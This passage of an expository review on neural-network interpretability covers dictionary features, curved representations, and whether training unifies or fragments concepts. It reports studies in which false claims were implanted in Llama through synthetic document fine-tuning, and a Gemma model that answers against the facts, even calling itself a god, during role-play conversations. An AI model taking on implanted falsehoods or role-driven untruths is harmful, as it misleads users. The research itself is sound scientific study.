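Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary only describes the same features in more detail, in which case researchers could choose whatever level of detail they liked. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features between them. Adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one sometimes reduced the reconstruction error, which meant that the smaller one had missed something. In other cases it increased the error, because the smaller dictionary already covered that information and now counted it twice. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

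Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but the features in large ones are often compounds. Leask and colleagues trained a further autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary to see whether a few simpler directions could rebuild each one. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, fame, Germany and words starting with a capital E. To check such breakdowns, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

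These parts aren't the network's true units either. The simpler directions explained only 55% of the variation in the originals, and the same pressure towards sparsity had shaped them. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, though they studied only two models. The number of features that represent a concept such as red therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the network.

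### One quantity cut into tiles

When a property comes in degrees, the splitting has no natural end. Suppose a layer represents a quantity as a point on a quarter of a circle of radius 1. Two directions, at 0° and 90°, can rebuild every point, but the penalty at 45° is 1.41. Adding a third direction at 45° reduces the highest penalty on the arc to 1.08, and adding two more reduces it to 1.02. A larger dictionary can always reduce the penalty slightly further by cutting the arc into shorter pieces.

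Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a real case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Much of the text language models learn from has fixed-width lines. To predict where each line will break, the model has to track how many characters the line contains so far, although it receives only tokens. An autoencoder-like dictionary of 10 million features contained ten that responded to this count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, the next from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count increased.

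Taken literally, the ten features are a patchwork of overlapping classifiers. To check, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95% of the variation among them. Each of the ten features covered a stretch of the curve, and combining neighbouring features reproduced it closely.

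The model also uses the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues removed those six dimensions, its predictions got much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere. They then took a line of 42 characters and, within the six dimensions alone, replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another count. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Attention heads later in the model, which move information between tokens, rotate the whole curve to compare the count with the line's width. An operation on the whole curve is better evidence of a single variable than the curve's smoothness is.

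Each average mixes lines of different widths, so it can't show whether the model uses the same curve for narrow and wide text. Gurnee and colleagues report that some of the features split by line width.

The opposite mistake was also possible. The count is represented along a curve that keeps rising in one direction, so a linear probe could predict it with an R² of 0.985. That result could wrongly suggest that the model stores the count along one straight line.

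Tiles also complicate the evidence from arithmetic, where switching off one type of heuristic unit mainly harmed the sums that fitted its pattern. Removing one tile from a continuous curve should have the same local effect. Some of the units that Nikankin and colleagues found for ranges of numbers could therefore belong to a common representation of size, though this wouldn't explain the units for even numbers or the models' scattered mistakes. Olah and colleagues found the same arrangement in vision, where each unit in a family detects a curved line at one angle. As they rotated an image, one unit's response faded while its neighbour's grew.

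### Which shapes a feature can capture

The examples so far suggest that the shape of a network's code affects how many features a dictionary needs. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026) make this precise in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*. They treat a concept as a set of activations and compare that set with the region where a chosen feature, or every feature in a chosen group, is active. There are three possible strengths of match.

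| Level | What the region must do |
|---|---|
| Detection | Include all of the concept's examples |
| Separation | Also exclude all other observed examples |
| Approximation | Also exclude activations unlike any observed so far, by fitting closely around the concept |

In a standard autoencoder, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can separate a concept's examples from other examples only if a flat boundary can. A group of features can separate more concepts because its region is the overlap of several such sides. Zhang and colleagues prove that some group can separate a concept exactly when the smallest convex region around the concept's examples contains no other examples. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A group can closely approximate a concept only if the concept itself is convex.

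The XOR label from the transfer tests, which no single flat boundary can separate, shows the difference between separation and approximation. Suppose one feature is active when x + y exceeds 0.5 and another when x + y is below 1.5. Of the four cases, only the positive ones, (0, 1) and (1, 0), activate both features, so the pair achieves separation. It doesn't achieve approximation because the strip between the two boundaries is infinite and includes activations far from the positive cases, such as (10, −9).

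A code that reverses between two contexts has this XOR form. A dictionary would need at least two features for the concept in that layer, even if a later layer merges the two contexts. If other examples lay between the concept's clusters, no group of jointly active features could pick out the concept either, and the dictionary would have to combine features with "or". The number of features needed depends on the layer and the shape of its code.

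Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on two-dimensional artificial data. For one concept that no single feature could separate, the best feature had an F1 of 0.41, while a group of four reached 0.85. They also found the best features for each concept, then looked for the concept those features fitted best. This was sometimes a different concept, especially when concepts overlapped. Their proofs show what features could do, but training may not find such features, especially in a language model's thousands of dimensions.

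### Does a network consist of features?

Counting features would still be a reasonable way to count concepts if features were the network's basic units. The strong feature hypothesis is that they are. On this view, everything a network represents is a direction, each direction has one meaning that people can understand, and a large enough catalogue of directions would fully describe what the network computes. There is plenty of evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions, but the strong hypothesis doesn't follow from it.

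One objection is that concepts that seem simple can be divided further, as "dog" can be divided into breeds and "greyhound" into individual greyhounds. A dictionary can keep dividing concepts until it has one feature per training example, but it has then memorised the data without explaining anything. Another objection is that a feature's meaning may depend on what the network does with it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but collecting the inputs that make the counter equal 4 would not reveal its role.

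The most serious objection is that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't represent anywhere as a separate item. A chess player might follow the rule for how a knight moves by looking up a stored statement of it, but something then has to apply the statement. If that always takes another stored rule, the explanation never ends, so at some point there must be machinery that simply behaves in the right way. A chess program may also prefer one move because a long search favoured it, with no feature anywhere for the reason. In the lamp example, a network could divide by the lamp's ratio without a feature for "correcting for the light". A catalogue might then list only the inputs and outputs of the division under different lamps, and look like a patchwork.

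Defenders of the hypothesis have good reason to expect directions where a network has to combine several properties and then decide something, because a decision based on a weighted sum has a flat boundary and therefore a direction at right angles to it. This supports features at the points of decision, but is little evidence about the computation in between. Defenders can also argue that a failure to find understandable features may only mean that the network's features don't match human concepts. Present methods can hardly distinguish this from the absence of features. A structure that clearly contributes to the computation but doesn't divide naturally into single directions would count against the hypothesis, and the curve for character counts comes close. Defenders could call the whole curve one feature, which seems sensible, but then a list of directions is no longer a list of features.

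Dictionaries can still be useful. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaks with only probes and swaps, and made little progress, partly because they were probing for the wrong quantities. They worked out where to look by examining the dictionary features.

### Checking whether a fragment is real

The easiest check is to train dictionaries of several sizes and sparsities. If the border between two fragments moves or disappears, it probably came from the method. A stable border is only weak evidence that the network itself is divided there, because artifacts of the method can also be stable. The character-count features appeared in dictionaries of different sizes even though each covered only part of a single curve, and absorption persisted at every size that Chanin and colleagues tried.

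For a property that comes in degrees, a researcher can fit a continuous model and test it on values left out of the fit. With character counts, the researcher could fit the curve without the counts from 60 to 70, then predict the average activations there. If the network represented counts with ten unrelated codes, there would be no reason to expect a good prediction. The researcher has to know which quantity to vary, which is easy for a count or a lamp's colour but much harder for truth. The researcher should also fit a separate curve for each context and compare them.

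The most informative check changes one fragment and tests the others, as interchange interventions do for the variables of an algorithm. The change has to involve something the fragments would share if they belonged to one concept. Deleting a fragment isn't enough, because the network would fail only on that fragment's cases whether the fragment was a tile or a separate rule. In the example with "sun" and "short", a researcher could find the direction for "starts with S" using "sun" and similar words, and subtract it from the activation for "short". This turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), and a network with one code for the letter should then fail to identify the first letter of "short". If the network instead stored the first letter of "short" along another direction, the subtraction would leave its answer unchanged, and the exception in the dictionary would reflect a real exception in the network.

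## What changes when a concept is revised

An experimenter can test for a single concept without examining the network's internals. In the carry-over test, which the lesson about surface C illustrated, the experimenter changes how the network applies a concept in one context, then measures whether its answers change in the others. They should change if the network uses a single concept, but not if it uses a patchwork of context-specific classifiers.

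Sometimes, though, a change should stay local. Suppose the white lamp's ratio has risen from 1 to 1.5 because its bulb has aged. Under this lamp, a trainer shows the network a surface whose signal ratio is 1.2. The surface's own ratio is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, so the trainer labels it "not red". If the network still treats the lamp as white, this example is the same as surface C, which also had a signal ratio of 1.2 under the white lamp and was labeled "not red". Training can correct the adjusting concept in two ways.

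| Correction | Signal ratio needed for "red", white lamp | Signal ratio needed for "red", blue lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the concept's threshold from 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5 |
| Change the estimate of the white lamp from 1 to 1.5 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 × 1/3 = 0.33 |

Both corrections give the same answers under the white lamp. But the aged bulb gives no reason to change answers under blue light, so only the second correction is right, and a network that applied the change there too would make new mistakes. A change that stays local therefore suggests a patchwork only if the lesson was about the concept, not the context. A fair test needs some cases that should change and others that should stay the same.

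### A conversation that reverses a probe

A conversation doesn't change a language model's weights, so its effects last only while the text remains in the prompt. It can still change how the model applies a concept to one topic, and researchers can check whether the model then applies the concept differently to other topics too. Lampinen and colleagues ran a study of this kind, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in its family. The opposite-day experiment described earlier was a preliminary experiment for that study.

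They wrote general yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and ran each one through the model with both possible answers. A logistic regression on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" gave them a factuality direction. If φ(q, a) is the score along that direction for answer a to question q, the margin is

margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)],

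where the sum runs over the questions. The subtraction removes anything that shifts both answers equally. A question whose answers score 2 and −1 adds 3 to the margin, and it still adds 3 if a conversation lowers both scores by 4. A negative margin therefore can't come from a misplaced threshold. It means that non-factual answers score higher overall.

Lampinen and colleagues refitted the direction after adding opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data. The refitted direction still worked on opposite day, and they used it for the rest of the study. They then replayed two longer conversations that other authors or models had written. In one, the assistant discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same in both, but the margin for questions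 about the conversation's topic turned negative.

The model's own answers changed in much the same way. The table gives the share it answered correctly.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

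Accuracy on questions about identity, such as "Are you a large language model?", fell by 27 percentage points after the conversation in which the assistant calls itself a god, which shows that the topic has no sharp boundary.

A similar reversal appeared when Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying a script. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories openly framed as fiction had much less effect. The margin hardly moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and it moved only somewhat more after one about a conscious language model named Gemma. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed weaker reversals than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion one showed little change.

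The reversal does not seem to be a revision of the model's concept of truth, because a new concept should also have changed the answers to the general questions. If the model instead kept its concept of truth and came to accept new claims about chakras or consciousness, that would explain why the general facts stayed stable, but not why the same claims changed sides with every speaker in the scripted argument.

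Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that the model plays whatever role the conversation suggests. This accounts for what happened in the argument, and for the weak effect of stories, where the assistant narrates and never speaks as a character. It also fits the result of another test, where the user asked for a review of the chakra conversation and the assistant criticised its own earlier replies. That single exchange moved the margin for chakra questions much of the way back, though not above zero. This view doesn't settle whether the model still represents the truth somewhere while it plays a role.

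Alternatively, the refitted direction may never have measured factuality. It was trained only on ordinary questions and opposite day, and a direction can separate the answers in both without tracking truth in a third context. It might track which answer suits the current speaker, with a correction for explicit instructions to invert. That would be consistent with the role-play account, but these experiments don't show whether the model also has a truth direction that role-play doesn't change. Training a probe on many role-plays and testing it on a new one would help answer this. If the probe still ranked the factual answers higher, the model would still be representing which answers are true while playing the role.

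The experiments also don't show that the factuality direction affects the answers, because Lampinen and colleagues read it after each answer was already in the prompt. To steer the model, they used another direction, fitted to the activations just before the answer to predict "yes". Without a preceding conversation, pushing the activations along this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push made "yes" less likely on questions about chakras. The effect did not reverse after the consciousness conversation. A direction that works as intended in one long conversation may therefore have the opposite effect in another.

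### Words that take on a new arrangement

A prompt can also give familiar words a new structure. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words made by stepping from one word to a random neighbour, without mentioning the grid. As the list grew, the words' average activations came to form a grid.

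A measure called Dirichlet energy tracks this. In its normalised form, it is the share of all squared distances between words that lies between neighbours:

energy = Σ over neighbouring pairs |h_u − h_v|² / Σ over all pairs |h_u − h_v|²

If three words in a row have activations of 0, 1 and 2, the neighbours are 1 apart and the energy is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4), or 0.33. Swapping the middle word's activation with an end word's would raise the energy to (1 + 4)/(1 + 1 + 4), or 0.83. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming a valid next word.

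The days of the week were a harder case, because the model already represents them as a ring in their usual order. Park and colleagues linked them in a scrambled order. The two dimensions with the most variation still showed the usual order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth, but the model followed the new order once it had enough context. The prompt had added a second arrangement without removing the first. This is sensible, since a puzzle about scrambled weekdays is no reason to change what "Tuesday" means elsewhere.

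A model can also hold two new arrangements at once. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two competing graphs and found both structures represented at the same time, in perpendicular sets of directions. Copying late-layer activations from a run on one graph into another run almost completely transferred the preference for that graph. They conclude that the model infers the structure and copies recent transitions in parallel.

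If the words have acquired new positions, those positions should help the model with other tasks that depend on them. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models. After the list of words, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it, and then asked about a new word. The models scored about 40% on the four-by-four grid and often less on other layouts. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid, so an inability to learn the rule can't explain all the failures.

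The models did worse even on the original task when the context changed slightly. They were good at naming a neighbouring word when they continued the list directly, but bad at it when the list was in the user's message and they had to answer in their own turn. The grid was about equally clear in the activations in both cases. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation "inert", meaning that a researcher can read it but the model doesn't use it for the task. In their tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025, had some success with words arranged in a line but failed on grids. Newer models may do better.

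*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) later showed that the prompt can affect whether a model uses a structure it has represented. The experiment put complete worked examples before the question, each with its own list and placement of the words. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families, and examples from graphs of a different shape also helped. Yet a probe for which words were neighbours scored about as well without the examples as with them, so the model represented the grid either way.

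When the prompt contained examples, the representation of the grid shifted in a direction nearly perpendicular to its original subspace, so probes trained on these prompts couldn't read the grid in prompts without examples. Matsutani and colleagues also erased the information about the grid and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions. The extra damage was greater when the prompt contained examples, so the model was relying more on the grid. This doesn't prove that the shift caused the improvement, since both came with the examples. But it does mean that a failure to transfer between contexts can reflect how a prompt presents the task, even when the model already has the representation the task needs.

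### Treating snow as road

Changes to the weights outlast the prompt. In 2021, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*, made such a change to VGG16, a photograph classifier that often failed on vehicles in snow. They took one photograph of a police van and replaced the road with a snow texture. Then they adjusted one layer so that the snowy area produced the output that the ordinary road had produced. The adjustment has the form

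W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ,

where W holds the layer's weights, d is the main direction of its inputs for snow, C describes how its inputs usually vary, and Λ is the vector that the method fits. For an input k, the weighted sums change by Λ multiplied by the single number dᵀC⁻¹k. This number is large for inputs that resemble snow and small for most others. The class of the picture doesn't appear in the formula.

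After this one edit, the classifier recognised several other classes better in real photographs of snowy roads. Santurkar and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the network, or training it further, on the same picture, but this brought no improvement. They found the same contrast in a larger set of artificial tests, such as giving vehicles wooden wheels. With three examples from one class, editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning corrected the class used for training but typically caused more errors than it fixed in the others.

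Since both methods began with the same network, the failure of fine-tuning can't show that the network had a separate concept of snow for each class. The picture was labeled "police van", and a network can learn to predict that label by associating snow with police vans. Santurkar and colleagues saw this kind of mistake in another test, where a classifier called household objects "iPod" when someone attached a note with that word. As with the aged bulb, one example supported two lessons, and fine-tuning sometimes made the classifier associate the note with the class of the training picture instead of with "iPod".

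The comparison is not entirely neutral. In the artificial tests, Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer and other settings using validation pictures that included other classes, so they selected for changes that carry over. They gave fine-tuning the same advantage, but it still did badly.

A change to how a network treats snow should also stay local, because snow on the road is a nuisance when recognising a car but could be a useful clue when recognising skis. On 246 ordinary test pictures containing snow, the edit lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 91.1%, or three fewer pictures classified correctly. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that the edit would be wrong if a class could not be recognised without its snow. They also left out cases where changing an object would destroy what the label depends on, such as altering the dog in a picture of a poodle.

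### Old abilities under a thin layer

Fine-tuning may also change a network's answers while barely changing the ability behind them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models whose abilities they had built in or trained themselves. One model counted a certain letter in a string, say "a", and they fine-tuned it to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount. If that amount is 2, the model can count three a's, add 2 and correctly answer 5, but this method gives wrong answers on any string where the difference isn't 2.

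In experiments by Jain and colleagues, fine-tuning seldom changed the underlying ability and usually added a step on top of it, which they call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or units could bring back the old behaviour, and a linear probe could still recover the old answers. A little further training also revived the old ability. Results from models trained on simple children's stories support the same account.

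A wrapper can make the carry-over test misleading in either direction. If it acts on every input, the new answer appears in every context even though the old concept remains underneath. If it acts only on inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data, the old answer returns elsewhere, and a single concept looks like two. The patchwork in the second case would be real, but the test would have created it. It is less clear how common wrappers are in large models, because Jain and colleagues deliberately made a shortcut available. Ying and colleagues found that truth directions changed after post-training, which suggests that some training changes a model more deeply than adding a wrapper does.

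### Facts and their consequences

Researchers have mostly tested carry-over in language models by editing a single fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, with questions about what should follow from each. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, four kinds of question cover facts that should change and two cover facts that shouldn't.

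| What the question tests | Example after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical rules | Prince is now also Carminowe's sibling |
| Facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records has a new sibling |
| Other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Existing answers that remain true | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
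| Unaffected relations | Prince's mother is the same |

Cohen and colleagues tested three popular editing methods on five language models. The methods usually changed the target fact but did poorly on most questions about the consequences of that change. Larger models did better on these questions. The best results came from stating the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights, though this method also had much room for improvement.

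A model that can draw a consequence from a fact in the prompt has at least some of the machinery for connecting the two, so when an edit to the weights doesn't change the consequence, the edit may have bypassed that machinery. Edits can also spread to the wrong places. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that these side effects mainly follow correlations in a model's internal representations, which need not match the logical connections between facts. If so, an edit can affect many other cases and still miss the ones it should change.

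### How deeply a belief goes

Editing methods that alter one sentence at a time are a narrow way to teach a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared one such method with a convincing prompt and with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, textbook pages and other texts that treat a false claim as true. They implanted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible recent events to a false law of gravity.

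For each claim, they first wrote a detailed account of a world in which it was true, partly because the claim alone doesn't determine its consequences. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, the length of the year might change, or something else might keep it the same. They had to decide such points before they could say which of the model's other beliefs should change.

One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance. None of these requests stated the claim. The sentence-level editing method did badly at getting the model to use implanted claims in such tasks. The prompt and the synthetic documents generally worked, though less reliably for the most absurd claims.

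This carry-over is broader than what Cohen and colleagues found, but the training documents made it easier to achieve. They came in many forms and drew on an account that already included some of the claim's implications. Slocum and colleagues found that this variety was a key reason the method worked better than training on paraphrases. A model can therefore do well in many contexts because its training covered many, without generalizing from one to the others. The oven code is better evidence of carry-over because programming tasks look little like the training documents.

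Next they challenged the beliefs by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to criticise a text containing the claim, and having a second model argue against the claim. The model often abandoned beliefs it had been given in the prompt, but it kept most of those from the documents, except for some of the least plausible. Longer reasoning made little difference in a separate test on Qwen3-32B.

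Ordinary truth probes usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, holding out one fact's data at a time. These probes still identified most of the false facts, though not the most plausible ones. They may have detected something other than disbelief, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

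The clearest inconsistency involved an implanted false law of gravity, under which doubling the distance divides the force by eight instead of four. The fine-tuned model used this law to solve physics problems, but correctly rejected it when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to find the error in a text that stated it. These answers contradict each other, as they could if the model had learned a patchwork of separate rules. However, asking for an error strongly hints that there is one, so the model may have adopted the role of a critic, or the training documents may have added a wrapper that the request did not trigger. In either case, the model could still use the real law after training on some 40,000 documents that contradicted it.

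## Does training unify concepts or fragment them?

Experiments on trained networks have found both shared codes and collections of narrow rules. Two arguments try to predict which of these training will usually produce. The argument for unity has four premises:

1. A network has limited capacity.
2. One shared rule costs less than many separate ones.
3. Training finds the cheaper solution.
4. More tasks and more data strengthen the pressure to share.

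The argument for fragmentation has three:

1. Training rewards only correct outputs.
2. Many internal arrangements give the same outputs.
3. Nothing merges rules that a network has learned separately.

Both arguments could be partly right, because training might allow fragments and still make them expensive.

### What a separate rule costs

Limited capacity is a doubtful explanation for why a network would learn one concept across contexts. A patchwork for three lamps needs only three thresholds, and a large language model has billions of weights. Units that respond to both cats and cars suggest that networks do run short of space, but training may still favor shared concepts even when a network has capacity to spare.

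That reason is often weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by one weight and its output by another, and the product of the two weights must be 1 in each of two contexts.

| Arrangement | Weights | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, active in both contexts | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Two units, each active in one context | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
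| Two units, both active in both contexts | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 2 |

Weight decay therefore discourages units that serve only one context. It does not discourage plain duplicates, because units that split the same computation together incur no larger a penalty than a single unit.

A shared rule may also need extra machinery, such as a way to estimate the lamp's light. If that machinery adds a penalty of c, the shared rule has a total penalty of 2 + c, while separate rules for n contexts have a total penalty of 2n. The shared rule's penalty is lower only if n is greater than 1 + c/2. With c = 10, the patchwork has the lower penalty for up to five lamps, the two are equal at six, and the shared rule has the lower penalty from seven. (The patchwork also has to switch its units on and off, which would reduce the number of lamps needed to favor sharing.) So whether one rule has a lower penalty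 than many depends on how many contexts the training data contain.

### From memorised cases to a rule

Even if a shared rule is more efficient than a patchwork, training may not find it. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, and a network with a working patchwork might have to perform worse before it could learn the shared rule. The best-known evidence that networks can make this change is grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly.

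In a 2023 paper that Kumar and colleagues discuss, Nanda and colleagues suggested that grokking may include a "cleanup" period, when the memorised solution disappears and leaves only the general one. That would contradict the claim that nothing merges separate rules, although removing old rules is not quite the same as merging them. They also noted that grokking depends on the exact amount of weight decay and training data. Grokking may be harder to produce in a large model that is learning many skills at once. The arithmetic heuristics in Pythia showed no sign of such a cleanup over most of its training.

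Kumar and colleagues give a possibly similar example from larger models. They told GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and asked how many things they had. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. GPT-4 got such questions right whatever the objects were.

GPT-4 may have learned one procedure for adding, or it may have learned separate procedures and seen enough examples to fill the gaps between them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that its answers would be the same in either case. GPT-3's mistake isn't strong evidence of separate procedures, since it comes from a single pair of questions.

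### Many tasks, one code

Better evidence supports the claim that more tasks strengthen the pressure to share. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) described each stimulus with five numbers, which could stand for properties such as a berry's colour and shape. They first used a network to scramble these numbers into a code with close to 200 dimensions. A classifier trained on half of the possible stimuli did much worse on the other half when it used this code instead of the original numbers.

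They then trained a second network to answer several yes/no questions about the scrambled stimuli. Each answer depended on which side of a random flat boundary the original five numbers lay. With only one question, the network's last hidden layer kept little except the answer. With eight questions, a linear classifier trained to answer a new question on half of the stimuli was more than 90% accurate on the other half. With nine, a linear readout trained on half of the stimuli to predict one of the original numbers reached an R² above 0.8 on the other half, although the network had been trained only on yes/no answers.

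This happens because all the answers depend on the same few variables. The answers to P questions about D variables vary along only about min(P, D) main dimensions. Ten questions about five variables therefore need roughly five dimensions, and training strengthens these because every output uses them. Johnston and Fusi found the same kind of code when they made every layer as wide as the input, so it can develop without a shortage of space.

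Some of the questions applied only to part of the range of stimuli, as a question about ripeness might apply only to certain fruits. In those cases, no single question gave the network information about the whole range. The network still developed a shared code, but it needed 14 questions to pass both tests. This is good evidence that training can combine what a network learns in separate contexts when the same variables matter in all of them.

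Training on many tasks isn't enough by itself to produce a strongly shared code. In another experiment, Johnston and Fusi divided the range of stimuli into a grid and gave each cell a random label, so the answer to one grid question did little to predict the answer to another. Training on these questions alone did not produce a strongly shared code. But when the network was also trained on 15 of the original questions, the shared code persisted even with more than 45 grid questions. The network seems to have used one structure for the related questions and added smaller, separate parts for the arbitrary ones.

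Recurrent networks, which process their inputs over time, give a similar result. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) trained readouts on three quarters of the range of inputs and tested them on the last quarter. The readouts reached a median R² of 0.96 on that last quarter, compared with 0.97 within the training range, and the gap shrank as the number of tasks increased.

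In both studies, the researchers chose a few variables and wrote tasks that depended on them. It is uncertain how far the results apply to a language model, because nobody can list the variables behind all human text or say how many of the model's tasks share them.

### Do different networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the representations are converging towards.

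*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenged this evidence. Larger networks have more layers, so a comparison that reports the best match between any two layers is more likely to find a high score by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that the challenge used random reshuffling to estimate how high the scores would be by chance. After this correction, the trend in overall similarity largely disappeared. Larger models still agreed more than smaller ones about which inputs were closest to each other, but not about the distances between them.

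Suppose one network places red, orange and blue at 0, 1 and 10 along a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 2.5. In both networks, red and orange are each other's nearest neighbours, and blue's nearest neighbour is orange. But blue is 9 units from orange in the first network and 1.5 in the second.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best score across many layers. They conclude that overall convergence remains an open question.

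Some of the similarity may also have little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using a measure of overall similarity where 1 is a perfect match. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained models 0.612, so training made them less alike. The remaining similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input before the model reaches a decision, and it was strongest on problems where the models reasoned badly.

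Even perfect convergence would be weak evidence for unified concepts, because two networks trained under the same lamps could learn the same patchwork. Two networks could also fail to converge even if each had a single concept of red, because they could encode it differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the hypothesis to the disjunction problem and warns that networks may agree because they have learned the same spurious correlations. For example, two networks that both learned "rud" would agree under every lamp, but both would be wrong under yellow light.

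### Room for fragments

The argument for fragmentation relies on the claims that training rewards only correct outputs and that many internal arrangements give the same outputs. The first claim is true of the part of training that measures errors, but weight decay and random disturbance of the weights also favour some arrangements over others. The second is better supported, since simple algebra proves it for linear networks.

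*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that two networks can give the same outputs on all the data they normally receive and still respond differently when someone intervenes on them. This explains how fragments could stay hidden, but doesn't show that training tends to produce them.

Training a network on more tasks may narrow the range of solutions it could learn. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained small networks to compute between one and six logic gates from the same two inputs, then counted how many different algorithms qualified as explanations of each network. The count fell as the number of gates rose to four and did not change significantly after that. This is only indirect evidence about which networks training could produce, because the paper counted the explanations that fit each trained network.

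### Two ways to draw a skull

Kumar and colleagues propose that conventional training tends to produce a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network splits the information behind one concept into disconnected pieces and uses them in different contexts. Entanglement means that things that should be independent affect each other, so that changing a person's hair colour in a generated image, for example, also changes the leaves in the background. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each ability and keeps separate abilities apart. Only fracture amounts to a patchwork, because a network could have a single concept of red that is entangled with its concept of brightness.

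The skull networks make fracture easy to see. Each network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the skull, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Each hidden unit's values across the pixels also form a picture. The left and right halves of the skull are like two contexts, and symmetry is the rule they could share.

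On Picbreeder, the website where people bred the first network, visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose which ones would be the parents of the next set. The software changed the networks' weights at random and sometimes added units and connections. Some units computed functions that are useful for regular patterns, such as

g(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1,

which is 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If later units receive x only through this function, everything they draw is symmetrical.

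To make a fair comparison, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered one without changing what it computed. They gave a second network the same layers and types of unit, but random starting weights, and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull.

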